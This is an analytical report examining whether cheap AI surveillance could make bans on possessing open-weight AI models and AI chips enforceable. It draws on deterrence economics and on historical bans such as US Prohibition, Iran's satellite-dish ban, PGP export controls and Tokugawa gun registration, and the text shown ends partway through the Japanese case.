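# Whether AI-enabled surveillance could make bans on AI models and chips enforceable

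## The question and the argument behind it

Governments have repeatedly banned things that large numbers of people already owned, and many of those bans failed. The usual explanation is that states could not afford to find and punish everyone who broke the law. Software can now read purchase records, power bills, network traffic and messages for far less than human inspectors would cost. If earlier bans failed because searching was too expensive, could cheap AI surveillance make a ban on AI models and the chips that run them enforceable?

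This report considers a possession ban, which makes it an offence to have a banned AI model or chip, as distinct from making, selling or using one. A holder is any person or organisation that has one. In automated monitoring, software collects and reads the records, images or messages, and people are involved only at the end or not at all.

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that competes with the best American ones. The Trump administration then considered forbidding American companies to run Chinese-made models, as Petti (2026) recounts in Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom*. By mid-October Washington had settled on narrower measures, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Even the ban considered in July would have restricted only which models companies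 may run. A ban on possession would have to reach every copy on every disk, and it is not obvious that any state could do that. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on downloadable models.

### Model files and AI chips

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights little by little. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model available for download in December 2026, has about 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about three terabytes, so it fits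 on an ordinary hard drive, and a copy works as well as the original.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access, so they can quickly cut off any customer. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and such models are already widely used. They account for around 80 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to suitable models, according to a figure Petti cites. Hugging Face, the central public repository, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

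AI chips are harder to reproduce than AI models. An AI chip is a processor built for data-centre AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, unlike the chips in phones, laptops and gaming computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a device that sells for less does not contain one, as Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Very few companies can make these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. It also reports that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

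Training a frontier model, one on par with the best that exist, takes thousands of AI chips wired together in one place and a great deal of power. Consumer hardware is a poor substitute because small chips have too little memory and lose too much time passing data to one another. Alexander reports that the largest training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. He cites an estimate from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a joint American and Chinese regime over AI, that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

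Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Sastry and colleagues observed that a single copy needs so little that it is extremely difficult to tell which computers are running it. This is more true of small models than of the largest ones. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro at a useful speed requires keeping all 3 trillion weights in fast memory at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this takes roughly twenty to forty of them, depending on how much the weights are compressed. At $40,000 each, that is about a million dollars of equipment, which a mid-sized company or university could afford but most households could not. Smaller models, and large ones that have been shrunk, run on much cheaper machines but give weaker results.

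So a ban on chips and a ban on models would depend on each other. Someone who has the largest model on a disk but no AI chips can do almost nothing with it, at least until hardware improves. But anyone with the chips could run a model as soon as they downloaded one.

### How far the downloadable models trail

The open-weight models already in circulation are good, which makes a possession ban matter more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The research group Epoch AI,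 using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

It is less clear whether the gap has narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* cites another Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, which would mean the lag has since shrunk considerably. But on Raschka's scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and several flagship releases since then have been two to six months behind. He also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer than any public index shows.

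By Alexander's figures, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and 93 days 29 days later. A published model does not improve, so its holder falls a day further behind every day unless somebody publishes a better one. A government that could stop new releases would therefore erode the public's position without having to search homes. Plan A takes this approach. It would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and Alexander stresses that it would not try to hunt down old copies. He adds that new releases may stop anyway, because recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and few companies will give a model away if that cost reaches $10 billion.

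A possession ban applies to the remaining stock of models and chips. Nobody knows how valuable that stock will be in five or ten years, because that depends on whether an old model still does useful work when others have much better ones.

### The five premises

The case for thinking that such a ban could now succeed runs as follows.

1. Past bans on widely held things failed mainly because enforcing them cost too much. The rival explanations are that the public never accepted the rule, that officials did not care to apply it, or that supplies kept arriving from abroad.
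2. Most of that cost lay in finding violators. Had the state known where each banned object was, it could have afforded the rest.
3. AI makes finding violators much cheaper, because software can do the reading and watching that used to need people.
4. Holding a model or a chip leaves traces that monitoring can read, such as a payment, a shipment, a steady draw of power, a large download or a message about any of these.
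5. The state can also manage the remaining steps: searching premises, proving cases, punishing offenders, keeping its own staff loyal and reaching holders in other countries.

If all five are true, a government or an alliance could make a possession ban hold where earlier states could not.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel states the reasoning behind premises 2 and 3 most plainly in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He observes that banks, phone carriers, internet providers and email companies already hold detailed records on nearly everyone, and that American law lets the government buy or obtain much of this in bulk without a warrant. No agency has ever had enough people to read it all. "That bottleneck goes away with AI," he writes, and he expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold a year. Patel is writing about mass surveillance in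 general. Applying his argument to a possession ban also requires premise 4, that reading the records would reveal who holds banned items.

Premise 4 looks much stronger for chips than for files. Sastry and colleagues rated computing hardware high on both detectability and excludability, which is the ease of keeping someone from having a thing. They rated trained models low on detectability and medium on excludability. A ban on chips can also achieve most of its purpose without being complete. If inspectors find nine tenths of the banned chips, only a tenth of the computing power remains, and the holders cannot easily make more. If inspectors find nine tenths of the copies of a model, the people who still have copies can restore the full number in days, so a ban on model files has to be close to complete or the state has to keep repeating the work.

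Premise 5 combines several different problems. An enforcement limit is anything that stops a state from enforcing a ban: missing information, too few staff, disloyal staff, lack of consent, or borders. Automated monitoring bears directly on missing information but, by itself, has little bearing on the other four. Patel makes a separate argument about disloyal staff. He says the Berlin Wall fell because border guards refused to shoot, and he expects AI systems to do nearly all the work of soldiers and police within twenty years. If those systems simply obey, they will remove the check on government that reluctant guards used to provide. Patel means this as a warning, and it is a forecast about machines that no police force has yet.

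### Why it matters whether access can be withdrawn

Many people argue that wide access to AI protects against a permanent concentration of power. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other organisations also signed, says that competition from open weights keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument about the industry, that an inordinate concentration of power becomes less likely or less extreme if more people can work with AI without depending on a handful of rich companies. People who make this argument have reason to fear a consolidator, meaning a government, alliance or other body that tries to gather control of advanced AI for itself and take it away from everyone else.

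This protection has to last, because access that a state can revoke protects people only until the state revokes it. If, for illustration, there were a one-in-twenty chance each year that some consolidator took access away, the odds would be slightly better than even that it would be gone within fourteen years. Whoever succeeds also gains the means to keep others from getting access back.

Both sides of the argument over open weights tend to assume that nobody can revoke a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts this among the dangers, writing in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The signatories of the NVIDIA letter concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*,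 a defence of open models, grants that they may be impossible to withdraw from circulation. These remarks are mostly about developers, though. A developer such as Moonshot cannot recall a file from a stranger's computer, but a state has search warrants, customs officers and prisons, and the five premises are about what it could achieve with them. If the premises hold, a government could still pull back released models, which would make them less dangerous than Amodei fears but also a weaker safeguard than the signatories hope.

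Patel doubts the safeguard for a different reason, which is that once open-weight models are good enough to take notes on a camera feed, a government that wants mass surveillance can use one even if AI companies refuse to help. On this view, wide access to models helps such governments as well as the public.

People who think a ban could be enforced argue that states have always had the power to punish violators and lacked only the knowledge of who they were, which AI can now supply. Opponents reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle, or that a copied model file leaves too few traces to be found. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position on the related question of export controls, arguing that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

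Whether such powers are desirable is a separate dispute. Supporters of tight control over advanced AI fear that a widely available model will help someone build a biological weapon, or that an unregulated race will leave one company or government dominant. Alexander, defending Plan A, compares its chip rules to the registration and inspection that American drug factories and pharmacies already face, and denies that the rules amount to a surveillance state.

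Critics see a threat to liberty and to competition. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up shielding the largest companies from rivals (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Patel fears that a power-hungry leader could use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to forbid whatever he dislikes.

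## What makes a ban enforceable

People obey laws out of habit and conscience as well as fear of punishment. Economists who study enforcement usually start with someone who obeys only out of fear, because that shows how much policing a law would need if nothing else led people to obey it.

The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. He argued that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts by breaking the law.

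To apply this to a possession ban, write b for what holding the model or chip is worth to its holder in a year. Write p for the detection probability, the chance that the state finds a given holder in that year, and F for the penalty, measured as the sum the holder would pay to avoid it. If the state punishes everyone it finds, and the holder neither likes nor dislikes risk, the holder gives the thing up when

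p × F > b

So the detection probability has to be higher than b divided by F. Suppose that holding a model is worth $2,000 a year (b) and that the holder would pay $50,000 to escape the penalty (F). The state then needs a detection probability above 4 percent a year. At 3 percent, the holder expects to lose $1,500 a year and keeps the model, and at 5 percent, the holder expects to lose $2,500 and gives it up.

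These figures are invented, and b would change over time. It would fall as a downloaded model became outdated, but it would rise if a consolidator also cut off lawful access to better models. If b rose to $10,000, the state would have to find and punish a fifth of all holders every year.

### Why harsher penalties are a poor substitute

By the formula alone, a state could avoid most of the work of detecting violations by making the penalty enormous. If a violator would pay $5 million to avoid the penalty, a detection probability just above 0.04 percent would be enough. Becker saw that this tempts governments because catching more people takes police, judges and juries, while a harsher sentence for the few who are caught seems to cost almost nothing. He thought this explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance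 of conviction.

This has several problems. Becker himself noted that juries and judges may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising F lowers the chance of punishment. Most people also have far less than $5 million to lose. And giving a minor offence the maximum penalty removes the deterrent to committing a worse one, a point that *The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* credits to the economist George Stigler. If keeping one model file carried the heaviest sentence available, a holder would risk nothing more by handing out copies.

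False accusations also affect how an enforcer should set penalties and detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) presents a model in which an enforcer sometimes accuses innocent people, and the harm to them grows faster than the penalty. An enforcer that ignores this harm picks the highest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible. If the enforcer counts the harm, and the harm rises with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on how much violators gain. When the gain doubles, the enforcer should double detection and keep the penalty the same.

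Studies of actual crime also suggest that detection deters people more than severe punishment does. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence, cut arrests by about 20 percent among people who already had two, but the added prison time probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies of young people reaching the age at which they are tried as adults found no convincing effect. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to hurt, but that lengthening an already long sentence deters few more people. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary,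 2017) reviews the economics literature and similarly finds that crime responds to police, with far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

Severity can still matter, depending on what the penalty takes away. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines. Drivers who were 11 or 12 km/h over the limit also began to receive three demerit points instead of one, and a driver with 12 points in three years can lose their licence. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras shortly before and after the change. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 percent, where both the fine and the points went up. There was no comparable fall where only the fine went up.

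Most of this research concerns street crime and driving, but the holders of AI chips would often be companies. Becker's theory implies that people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. The data he cited on seven major felonies were consistent with offenders liking risk. A firm with lawyers, insurers and a million dollars of equipment in one room is probably more cautious than a burglar, so heavy penalties might deter firms with chips more than individuals with model files.

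Even a cautious holder must believe that someone is monitoring before a penalty will deter them. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) uses the same ratio of benefit to penalty as its threshold for deterrence, but lets the enforcer decide from day to day whether to keep monitoring. In that setting, severe penalties deter only if the enforcer is committed to gathering information.

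### The same capacity can support defiance or compliance

In practice, the detection probability depends on how many other people are breaking the law, though so far we have treated it as a number the state chooses. Case capacity is the number of detected violations that a state can investigate, prove and punish in a given period. Suppose it is 100,000 a year, and the benefit and penalty are the same as before.

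If 10 million people hold the banned model, each faces a 1 percent chance of punishment and an expected loss of $500. That is less than the $2,000 benefit of keeping the model, so they all keep it. If 1 million people hold it, each faces a 10 percent chance and an expected loss of $5,000, so they give it up. The law, the penalty and the size of the police force are the same either way. The dividing line is 2.5 million holders, where 100,000 cases give each holder the 4 percent chance of punishment that the state needs. Defiance sustains itself if more people than that hold the model, and compliance does if fewer do.

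Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this effect enforcement swamping. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005) illustrates it with 1,000 commuters who can park legally for $10 or illegally at the risk of a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everybody parks illegally, each driver expects to lose $3 a day, less than the $10 fee, and has no reason to stop. If everybody else parks legally, a lone offender is certain to get a ticket. Punishment is also far more common when everybody parks illegally, because the attendant writes 100 tickets every day without deterring anyone.

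*Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024) treats the same problem as one of credibility. An enforcer with a fixed budget can carry out its threats only if few people break the law, so a high crime rate can result simply because people expect one.

A state that starts with more violations than it can effectively punish has several ways to bring them down. One is to add enforcement capacity temporarily. In Kleiman's car park, four attendants raise the expected fine to $12, drivers begin to pay for parking, and most of the attendants can then move elsewhere. In the banned-model example, the state would need capacity for more than 400,000 cases a year to start this process.

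An enforcer can also concentrate its limited resources. Kleiman's single attendant could always start at the front of the car park, making tickets certain for the first 100 cars. Once those drivers stop offending, tickets become certain for cars further back, and eventually for every space. Warning drivers in advance speeds this up if the threat is real. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2004) shows that focusing on one group can be better than spreading effort evenly, even when that group offends no more than others.

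Timing also matters. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, show that when violations become more profitable, enforcement has more effect before the illegal market grows than after. In the model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a society with little crime can lower its fines somewhat without much effect, but if they fall below a critical level, crime jumps, and restoring the old fine does not bring it back down. A ban on model files would start late because people have been downloading them freely for years. Few households own an AI chip, so a ban on those would start with many fewer holders.

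Swamping is mainly a theoretical result, and real cases fit it less neatly. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, find that a higher crime rate can lower the expected punishment or raise it, for instance if alarmed voters pay for more police. Holders also differ in how much they gain from keeping a model, so compliance would spread gradually, and those who value the model most would give it up last. Kleiman adds that a compliant population could still overwhelm a small force if everyone broke the law on the same day. He thought this unlikely for commuters breaking parking rules, because they do not coordinate. People who share AI models already talk to one another online and might find it easier to organise.

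### From noticing a holder to preventing replacement

The formula assumed that the state punishes everyone it finds. Between a first sign of a violation and a ban that holds, however, there are six stages:

1. Notice: the state gets a sign that somebody has a banned model or chip.
2. Identify: it connects the sign to a particular person or organisation and a place.
3. Prove: it gathers evidence that satisfies a court or whoever else decides.
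4. Seize or disable: it takes the thing away or makes it useless.
5. Punish: it imposes the penalty.
6. Prevent replacement: it stops the holder, or someone else, from getting another.

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If the state notices half of all holders, identifies half of those and proves its case against half of the people it identifies, it can punish at most one holder in eight. *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon* combines stages in this way, defining p in its version of the formula as the probability that the state both detects illegal clearing and effectively punishes it.

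Detecting a violation doesn't always identify the violator, as Queensland's speed cameras show. Fixed cameras photograph a car from the front, which usually shows who is driving. Mobile cameras may photograph it from behind, and the registered owner can then name somebody else as the driver. Gauriot and Wisniewska found that when demerit points increased, owners caught by mobile cameras named other drivers more often. They found no such change with fixed cameras. Both kinds of camera detected the speeding, but the heavier penalty gave owners more reason to exploit doubt about who was driving. A computer in a shared office or household could create similar doubt about who used it.

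Making violations easier to notice helps only until a later stage becomes the bottleneck. If the state can handle 100,000 cases a year but notices only 20,000 of the 10 million holders in the earlier example, each holder faces a 0.2 percent chance of punishment. Software that raises the number noticed to 100,000 increases that chance to 1 percent. Software that raises it to 5 million adds nothing further, because the state can still punish only 100,000 people.

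This is a problem for premise 2, the claim that finding violators accounted for most of the cost of past bans. Becker anticipated the technological part of the argument, listing wiretapping and computers among the things that make enforcement cheaper. He also cited an estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 percent of American police costs in the 1960s. But those wages paid for interviews, searches and arrests as well as surveillance, so the estimate does not show how much of the work software could take over.

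A state that could not prosecute every known holder could still use a list of them to concentrate its enforcement. It could warn 2 million of the 10 million holders that it will target them first. If it spent all 100,000 cases on that group, each member would face a 5 percent chance of punishment, enough to make compliance worthwhile. It could then turn to the next 2 million, and would reach everyone in five rounds without hiring anyone. This seems to be the best argument that monitoring alone could tip a population into compliance. But it depends on preventing people from replacing what they gave up once enforcement moves to the next group, which is much harder for model files than for chips.

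Research on how the certainty of punishment deters crime gives only partial support to enforcing a ban through AI surveillance. Nagin notes that the evidence is almost all about the chance of being caught, with little about the chance of conviction or punishment afterward. He also thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, through their visible presence. People can't see software that reads power bills, so the state would have to tell them about it and then make enough arrests for them to believe it. Government publicity can fail. A year after Queensland reformed its speeding penalties, two thirds of drivers in a survey could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket.

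### Five enforcement limits

Any of the five enforcement limits can make a ban fail, and more than one can do so at the same stage. The table lists the signs that would point to each.

| Limit | What the state lacks | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge of who holds the banned thing | Police and courts have time to spare and punish nearly every holder they learn of. A leaked customer list produces a jump in cases. |
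| Staff | Enough people to search, prove and punish | Known violations wait in a queue. Hiring leads to more punishments even without new leads. |
| Loyalty of staff | Officials who will apply the rule | Cases per officer fall, or differ widely between units with similar leads. Officials take bribes or warn suspects. |
| Consent | A public that accepts the rule | People hold the thing openly, witnesses keep quiet and juries acquit against the evidence. |
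| Borders | Power over suppliers and holders abroad | Seizures rise at home, but imports soon replace what the state took, or holders move their equipment to another country. |

*Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* gives a comparable list of obstacles to enforcing wildlife and fisheries rules: scarce resources, the difficulty of detection, weak political will and the ingenuity of offenders.

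One sign is rarely enough to tell the limits apart. Many known violations may go unpunished because there are too few staff, because officers ignore them, or because prosecutors expect juries to acquit. A better test is to see what happens when one of these factors changes and the others stay roughly the same. Nagin describes two such cases. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force, and street robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less. This was purely a loss of staff, and it had the most effect where control depended on visible officers. In Cincinnati, after a police shooting led to riots and a federal investigation in 2001, the city kept its police force but officers became less willing to act. They made fewer arrests for minor offences, and crime rose.

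The best test of what limits enforcement of a possession ban would be a sudden gain in information, such as a seized sales ledger that names thousands of holders. If punishments and surrenders followed quickly, lack of information had been the limit. If the state did not act on the names, the next things to check would be whether extra investigators cleared the backlog, and then whether juries convicted. Two limits can also apply at once, so that removing only one achieves little. If a state had five million names, too few courts, and juries that refused to convict, it would gain almost nothing by appointing more judges.

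## Why earlier bans failed or held

Premises 1 and 2 are that earlier bans on widely held things failed mainly because enforcement cost too much, and that most of the cost came from finding violators. Six well-known cases offer a way to check them. Alcohol Prohibition in the United States, Iran's ban on satellite dishes and American controls on encryption software all failed. Gun control in Tokugawa Japan, typewriter registration in communist Romania and Britain's 1997 handgun ban are reputed to have held, at least in part.

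Only the Iranian and British rules banned possession outright. Prohibition covered making, selling and transporting liquor, and the encryption rules covered exports. The Japanese and Romanian authorities let people keep guns and typewriters with a licence. The other four cases are still useful because in each a government tried to control something that many people had or wanted.

### Alcohol in the United States

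Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. Federal law did not punish people for buying a drink, and nobody had a list of drinkers. The fullest account of how Prohibition was enforced is the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) by the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover set up in 1929. The report describes all five enforcement limits.

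The federal Prohibition service was short of staff from the start. Its enforcement branch had 1,512 people in 1920, about one for every 70,000 Americans, and 2,836 in 1930, by the Wickersham Commission's count. The Coast Guard, the customs service and some state police forces helped, often grudgingly. Most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920. On average, nearly 40 percent of the enforcement branch left each year. Nobody trained the agents until 1927. When the government made staff take a civil service exam that year, 59 percent failed.

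Enforcement officials wanted far more agents. The commission's chapter *Plans Which Have Been Proposed Toward More Effective Enforcement*, reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, cites one administrator who thought a single large city needed 200 agents. A state police chief asked for 1,000 federal agents for his state, when the whole country had about 1,500. The commission itself recommended 60 percent more agents.

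More Prohibition agents would have found more violations, but the courts could not handle the cases they already had. Liquor prosecutions in the federal courts rose sevenfold in the first five years. To clear the backlog, prosecutors in several cities offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas, and in the year to June 1930 more than eight ninths of convictions came from such pleas. Across the federal courts, 41.4 percent of convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested city districts the figures were 6.3, 5.0 and 3.9 percent. Organised traffickers could treat the fines as a business expense. In those cities, enforcement was limited by how many cases the courts could process, so a cheaper way of finding speakeasies would have added to the backlog.

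Many people violated Prohibition openly. The Wickersham Commission described businessmen, professionals and their families drinking "in quite frank disregard" of the law at clubs, hotels and public dinners. The people who ran large operations were better hidden, and agents caught them much less easily than small offenders. Making beer and wine at home also stayed out of sight, and agents largely gave up on stopping it, partly because they could not freely search houses. Better information would have helped most against the organisers of large operations.

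AI-enabled surveillance might also have helped against corruption. Of 17,972 people appointed to the Prohibition service by June 1930, the government dismissed 1,604, about 9 percent, for causes such as bribery, extortion and theft. The commission warned that this counted only offences that had come to light. Bribery is a hidden crime, so a state that could cheaply monitor its own officials might catch more of it. But somebody would still have to act on the results, and the commission found cases in which police, prosecutors and administrators of whole communities had taken part in the corruption.

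Much of the country did not consent to Prohibition. Juries paid little attention to Prohibition agents' testimony, and federal prosecutors lost confidence in cases that relied on it. Fewer than half the states funded any enforcement of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023). Roberts (2001), in a thesis on Prohibition policy, puts much of the blame on the ambiguous wording of the Eighteenth Amendment, which gave the states and the federal government "concurrent power" to enforce it, so each could leave the work to the other.

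In May 1923 New York repealed its state law enforcing Prohibition. According to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998), this left about 250 federal agents to do what had been the job of 25,000 state and local officers. The ban was effectively dead in much of the state. Unlike the German arrest of the Danish police, this was probably not just a loss of staff. Public consent had probably gone first, since legislators would hardly have repealed the law if their voters had wanted it enforced. The 25,000 officers may not have been achieving much anyway, since an opponent of Prohibition testified to the Senate in 1926 that the ban fared about as badly in states that had kept their enforcement laws (Schaffer Library of Drug Policy).

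The borders were also hard to police, with nearly 19,000 miles of United States coast, lakeshore and land frontier to watch. Even a sealed border would not have stopped supply, because alcohol is easy to make. Output of corn sugar, a raw material for illicit whisky, grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929.

Prohibition left no legal sales to count, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from deaths, mental illness and crime. By their estimate, consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. It was almost the same just after repeal as just before, which suggests that the law was no longer reducing drinking by 1933.

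Jeffrey Miron's later work suggests a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999) concluded that Prohibition reduced drinking only modestly and may have increased it. One explanation he offers is that black-market suppliers could evade the rules and taxes cheaply, so prices did not rise much. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron 2003) compared death rates across states and found that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 percent. All three studies suggest that the ban had fairly little effect by the end.

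The early drop came even though enforcement was at its weakest then. The commission explained that at first nobody knew how far the federal government would go, so violators were cautious and operated on a small scale. Soon after 1921 they learned that breaking the law was easy. Drivers in Kleiman's car park would behave the same way if they first assumed that the attendant could ticket everyone and then noticed that he could not. The commission also gave two more practical reasons for the drop, which were that bootleggers had not yet organised and that some people were still drinking their private stocks.

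### Satellite dishes in Iran

Iran has banned satellite television equipment since the 1990s. Anyone who uses, distributes or repairs it can be fined up to $2,800, and police raid neighbourhoods and take dishes off roofs, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran destroys 100,000 'illegal' satellite dishes*. The authorities destroyed 100,000 dishes at a ceremony in July 2016. The head of the Basij militia, General Mohammad Reza Naghdi, said Iranians had voluntarily handed in a million.

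In the same week the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that most people used a satellite dish and that 70 percent of Iranians were breaking the law. Radio Zamaneh's *Guidance minister reports on use of satellite dishes* records that on another occasion he put the figure at 60 percent of Tehran residents. Jannati wanted the law changed, so he had a reason to give high estimates. But nobody in the dispute seems to have thought dishes were rare.

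The state seized so few dishes that an owner had little to fear. Iran had about 24 million households in 2016. If 70 percent of them had a dish, the 100,000 the state destroyed were 0.6 percent of the total. Even if police had seized all of these in one year and every owner caught had paid the maximum fine, an owner's expected penalty would have been only about $17 a year, plus the risk of having to buy another dish. Dozens of foreign channels broadcast in Farsi, and the state controlled all domestic television, so a dish was probably worth more than $17 a year to most families.

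Police had little trouble finding banned satellite dishes. A dish needs a clear view of the sky, so most owners put it on a roof or balcony where anyone can see it. The police could have spent every working day on violations they already knew about.

Iranian officials did not agree that the ban was worth enforcing. Dawn's *Iran destroys 100000 satellite dishes* (2016) reports that President Hassan Rouhani repeatedly called it unnecessary and counterproductive, while Naghdi attacked Jannati for criticising it. Official positions had conflicted before. Global Voices' *Iran* (2006) quotes a blogger who noted, as an earlier crackdown began, that a presidential adviser had promised a year before that everyone was free to own a dish. Enforcement was intermittent, so an owner who lost a dish could wait for the crackdown to end and buy another.

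The government also jammed satellite signals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Iran destroy 100,000 satellite dishes?* Jamming makes every dish in range less useful without requiring the state to find any of them. It works because dishes depend on a continuing service from outside, which a downloaded model does not need.

### Encryption software in the United States

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. In the early 1990s Americans could use strong encryption at home, but the government restricted its export much as it restricted the export of weapons. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which encrypts email. He later told a court that he gave it away so that it would spread widely before Congress could make such software illegal.

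PGP soon spread around the world. The government spent three years investigating Zimmermann for criminal violations of the export rules, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002). Prosecutors dropped the investigation on 11 January 1996. Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995) had already described PGP as the most widely used email encryption software in the world. He had no company behind it and no paid staff.

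In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of the encryption program PGP, the text from which a programmer can rebuild the software, as a $55 book. The publisher had already asked the State Department to confirm that the export rules did not cover the book. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains why this was awkward for the government. American law strongly protects books, so officials could hardly forbid the export, and a court might have struck down the controls on encryption altogether if they had refused permission. But if the code could leave the country on paper, it made little sense to prosecute someone for sending it electronically.

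In 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules. The Internet Hall of Fame attributes the change to the realisation that nobody could contain software the way they could contain rocket motors.

Investigators knew that Zimmermann had written PGP, but they may not have known who had sent it abroad. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that he maintained he had not put it on the internet, and that prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the posting. Better network records might have identified the sender, but a conviction would not have removed any copies from computers in other countries. The main obstacle was that American police had no power there, and the ease of copying PGP made this problem much worse.

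PGP is the closest of the six cases to an open-weight model, but it differs in two ways. Nobody tried to take the program away from Americans who had it, so the case doesn't show what a determined government could do with search warrants at home. PGP's source code was also short enough to print, which let Zimmermann export it as a book. The three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill millions of volumes, so its publisher could not do the same.

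### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most commonly cited success is Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms, which Japanese historians have rejected since the 1980s because the archives are full of evidence of guns. Enomoto (2018) shows this in a response to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free, and writers on both sides of the American gun debate have repeated his claim.

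In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms. In practice, officials mainly cared about who could carry a sword in public, since swords marked the warrior class. Villagers kept their guns to hunt and to drive animals off their crops. In part of Kumamoto, a regional lord's territory, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while warriors had only 200.

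A system of registration did hold. Domains kept detailed records of villagers' guns, and the villages ran the system from day to day. In one village a man lost permission to use his gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and they gave it to someone they trusted. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using, and had to tell the domain when a gun needed repair or replacement.

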